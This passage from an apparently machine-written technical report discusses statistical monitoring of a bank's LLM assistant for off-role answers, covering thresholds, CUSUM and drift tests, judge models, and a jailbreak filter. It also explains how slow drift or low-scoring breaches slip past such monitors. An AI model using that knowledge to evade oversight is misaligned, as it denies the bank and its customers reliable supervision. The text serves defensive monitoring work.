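whenever this is positive. With δ = 2% and P(s) = 0.9, that is 0.8. The cache then reuses the answer 20% of the time and is wrong in 10% of those cases, which makes 2%. In practice, vCache uses a cautious estimate of P(s) to allow for having few observations.

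Compared with fixed cut-offs on 60,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, vCache had up to 12.5 times as many cache hits or up to 26 times fewer errors. It met its error limit throughout, but it reused few answers on another collection when the limit was below 1.5%. Raising a fixed cut-off doesn't always lower the error rate. In *InstCache* (2024), an LLM judge rated 29.9% of a small embedder's matches wrong at a cut-off of 0.90 and 33.6% at 0.95.

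The bank can't easily copy vCache, which gets a label whenever it runs the model and compares the new answer with the stored one. A person or a judge has to label whether a response fits the role, and the bank has two thousand reference texts. If a judge supplies the labels, the guarantee covers only agreement with the judge. *Many Steps into One* (2026) makes a similar point about its own version of vCache, where 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong because the model's original answers were wrong about as often.

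Schroeder and colleagues also found that the error rate of fixed cut-offs rose as the cache filled up. A nearest-neighbour detector has a similar problem when its reference set grows. Adding texts can only bring the nearest one closer, so scores fall and the detector misses more off-role responses. The bank should recompute its threshold whenever it adds reference texts, even if all of them are good.

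### Alarms over a conversation

With a 1% false positive rate per response, a clean conversation of 20 responses has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of getting at least one flag if the errors are independent. They usually aren't, because a customer who writes in an unusual language gets one unusual answer after another. The false alarms then cluster in fewer conversations.

To flag only 1% of clean 20-response conversations, the bank would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per response, and the percentile rule can't flag anything at that rate with fewer than about 2,000 calibration responses. Requiring two flags in the same conversation reduces the share of clean conversations flagged to 1.7%, again assuming independence, but misses every conversation with a single breach. The bank could avoid assuming independence by taking the highest response score from each clean conversation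 and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. This requires entire conversations that staff have read, preferably grouped by length.

A running average of scores is better for detecting role drift than a count of flags. Suppose in-role scores follow a bell curve, the bank averages the scores of the last five responses, and the threshold is set for a 1% false positive rate in each case.

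| What happens | Flag by single score | Flag by average of five |
|---|---|---|
| All five responses score one standard deviation higher | 9% each | 46% |
| One response scores three standard deviations higher | 75% | 16% |

Averaging scores across responses is much better than scoring each response individually at detecting a slight change in manner that affects every response, but much worse at detecting a single fund recommendation. The bank can use both methods, with a separate threshold for each.

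A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids having to choose how many responses to average. Let z be a response's score minus the in-role average, divided by the in-role standard deviation. After each response, the detector computes

C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, makes C fall back towards 0 while the scores are ordinary. If they stay high, the excess builds up.

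For a CUSUM, the average run length replaces the false positive rate. It is the average number of responses before a false alarm. The other measure is the detection delay, the number of responses it takes to detect a real change. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and independent, normally distributed scores, false alarms come about 940 responses apart, and the CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 10 responses. With h = 10, false alarms come about 141,000 responses apart and the delay is about 20. At 100,000 responses a day, raising h from 5 to 10 reduces false alarms from about a hundred a day to fewer than one. Ten responses is a long delay within one conversation, so a CUSUM is more useful on the combined stream.

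### Detecting a shift in the whole stream

A flag is a reason to read one response, but an alarm on the stream means only that recent responses, taken together, differ from earlier ones, and staff then have to find out why. The alarm can be reliable even when individual flags are poor. Suppose off-role responses score two standard deviations higher on average than in-role ones, and a faulty prompt raises their share from 0.5% to 5%. The average of all scores rises by only 0.09 standard deviations. But an hour of the bank's traffic contains about 4,200 responses, so the random error in the hourly average is about 0.015 standard deviations, and the rise is nearly six times that. The real margin would be smaller because responses within a conversation resemble one another. If the additional off-role responses score like ordinary answers, the average won't move at all.

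*The Dice Roll Method* lists two standard checks for streams. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 scores on each of two days, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is already statistically significant, so the bank should look at the size of the gap rather than the significance. The population stability index (PSI) divides the scores into bands and adds up

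(share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

which equals the KL divergences in both directions added together. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no real change. If the share of responses above the threshold triples from 1% to 3% and the rest keep their shape, the PSI is only about 0.02, so this rule would ignore three times as many flags.

Zhou and colleagues' method learns what to look for as the data arrive. Before each new text, it fits a classifier f to guess how recent texts differ from earlier ones. It then computes r, which is f for the new text minus the average of f over a calibration set, and updates

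M = (1 + previous M) × (1 + λr)

where λ is a small constant. If nothing has changed, r averages about 0. An alarm at M = 1,000 then gives an average run length of at least about 1,000 texts. Strictly, the proof covers only large calibration sets and independent texts, but in their experiments 30 calibration texts were enough.

The comparison monitor tracked each text's distance from the average of the calibration set, much like the bank's simplest score. The adaptive monitors detected the update to the clinical notes much faster. In restaurant reviews where mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, even a fixed monitor with a hand-written description of ambiance was slow to detect the change. This is another reason not to rely too much on anchors for changes the bank expects.

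### Persistent homology on embedding streams

Some researchers use persistent homology to look for changes in the shape of the embeddings. They grow a ball around each point and record the ball sizes at which separate groups merge and loops appear or fill in. This could detect a change that leaves the average and overall spread the same.

In 2026, Yang, in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, compared eight features of this kind with six classical baselines, using two datasets and two embedders. The strongest baseline on rearranged embeddings was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of texts, X and Y, by

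MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by a bandwidth. When Yang rearranged the embeddings but kept their average exactly the same, a measure of how groups merge reached an AUROC of 0.858, and MMD reached 0.782. When the mix of subtopics changed, the classical methods did better. No method did more than moderately well on changes of style, which are the closest of the three to a change in an assistant's manner.

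MMD's result may depend on the bandwidth. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, tested MMD on windows of 200 texts whose distribution of embeddings had changed shape but kept the same average and covariance. MMD's AUROC was 0.60 with the default bandwidth and 1.00 with a quarter of that bandwidth. The table shows the share of changed windows that each method caught in the same kind of test.

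| Method | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Time per window |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent homology, first landscape | 0% | 4.64 ms |
| Persistent homology, total persistence | 75% | 4.64 ms |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 64% | 0.46 ms |
| MMD, suitable bandwidth | 100% | 1.01 ms |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on Mahalanobis distances | 100% | 0.15 ms |
| Kurtosis | 100% | 0.04 ms |

The first two rows are different summaries of the same calculation. Kurtosis here is the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance, so a few very distant texts raise it a lot. Kurtosis took 1/116 as long as persistent homology and detected more. When Kaleche set each method to give one false alarm every 100 windows on average, total persistence, kurtosis, MMD and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test all detected the change in the first window.

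The two studies used different artificial changes, so they don't contradict each other. For the bank, the better starting point is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the Mahalanobis distances it already computes. The changes in both studies were unlike rare breaches, since at 0.5% prevalence a window of 200 responses contains only one off-role response on average. Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, adds that simple vector measures react quickly to small shifts but soon level off, so they are better at detecting a change than measuring its size.

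### What a flag should trigger

The right threshold depends on what happens after a response is flagged. The table uses the earlier bank example of 100,000 responses a day, 500 of them off-role.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | False alarms a day | Breaches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the response | Some storage | 0.2 | 11,940 | 375 |
| Ask a judge | One model call | 0.2 | 11,940 | 375 |
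| Send to staff | Two minutes | 0.4 | 995 | 225 |
| Block | A customer loses a correct answer | 0.5 | 199 | 150 |

Even at the strictest threshold, most of the blocked responses would be good responses. Combining the detector with a judge helps considerably. Suppose the judge again has 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate. If it reads only responses that score above 0.2, it flags about 338 breaches and 358 good responses. Staff then read 696 flags instead of 1,220 and see more breaches. If the bank blocks only responses that score above 0.4 and that the judge also flags, it blocks about 203 breaches and 30 good responses.

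These figures assume the judge is equally accurate at every score. It may well make more mistakes on unusual but harmless answers, which are also the ones the detector flags. The judge also never reads the 125 breaches that score below 0.2, and many of those could be fund recommendations.

A judge that must approve a response before the customer sees it adds a delay. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) raises this objection to having a judge check cached answers before they are sent. At a threshold of 0.2, about 12% of the bank's customers would wait. Running the judge after the response is sent avoids the delay and is good enough for logging and review, but it is too late to stop a breach.

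The replacement text also affects how many mistakes the bank can tolerate. If the bank replaces blocked responses with a standard refusal, blocking the poem refusal does almost no harm, because the customer still gets a refusal. False alarms on ordinary questions matter more, because blocking a response like the fee answer leaves the customer without information the bank should have given.

### Feeding reviewed cases back

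Each flag that staff review provides a label, and these labels can be used to update the detector. *AdaptiveGuard* describes a filter that updates itself this way, though it scores requests rather than responses. When a prompt's Mahalanobis distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training prompts, the filter treats the prompt as a possible new attack and retrains a small part of its model on it. In tests on ten kinds of jailbreak, the filter reached its best performance after a median of two updates, and its F1 score on familiar prompts stayed at about 85%.

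The detection step had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8% on 1,050 attacks and 954 ordinary prompts. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.5%, higher than the 1% expected from a 99th-percentile threshold. This is probably in part because the threshold came from the prompts used for fitting. If 0.5% of prompts were attacks, about one flag in eight would be correct.

However, the researchers tested the updates only on attacks that the filter had correctly detected, so the training included no false alarms. In real use without review, most updates would teach the filter that ordinary prompts are unsafe. One of the ten attacks was a harmful request translated into Zulu, and it's unclear from the tests whether training on it makes the filter block harmless prompts in Zulu.

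A bank that adds unflagged answers to its reference set risks the opposite error. Suppose the detector flags anything more than 0.40 from the average reference answer, and the assistant's answers move 0.05 further from the role each month. With a fixed reference set, they reach the threshold after eight months. If the bank rebuilds the set every month from the previous month's unflagged answers, the distance stays at about 0.05 and the detector never flags the drift. Fund recommendations that score below the threshold would also enter the set.

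Only responses that staff have read and approved should therefore enter the reference set, with a record of the date and the reason. The bank should also keep the original reference set and a fixed set of labelled off-role responses. After each update, it can rescore those off-role responses and apply the new threshold. If the detector now misses fund recommendations it used to catch, the bank should undo the update. Scoring new in-role answers against both the current and original reference sets would reveal slow drift, though the bank has to check whether a new product or a deliberate prompt change explains it.
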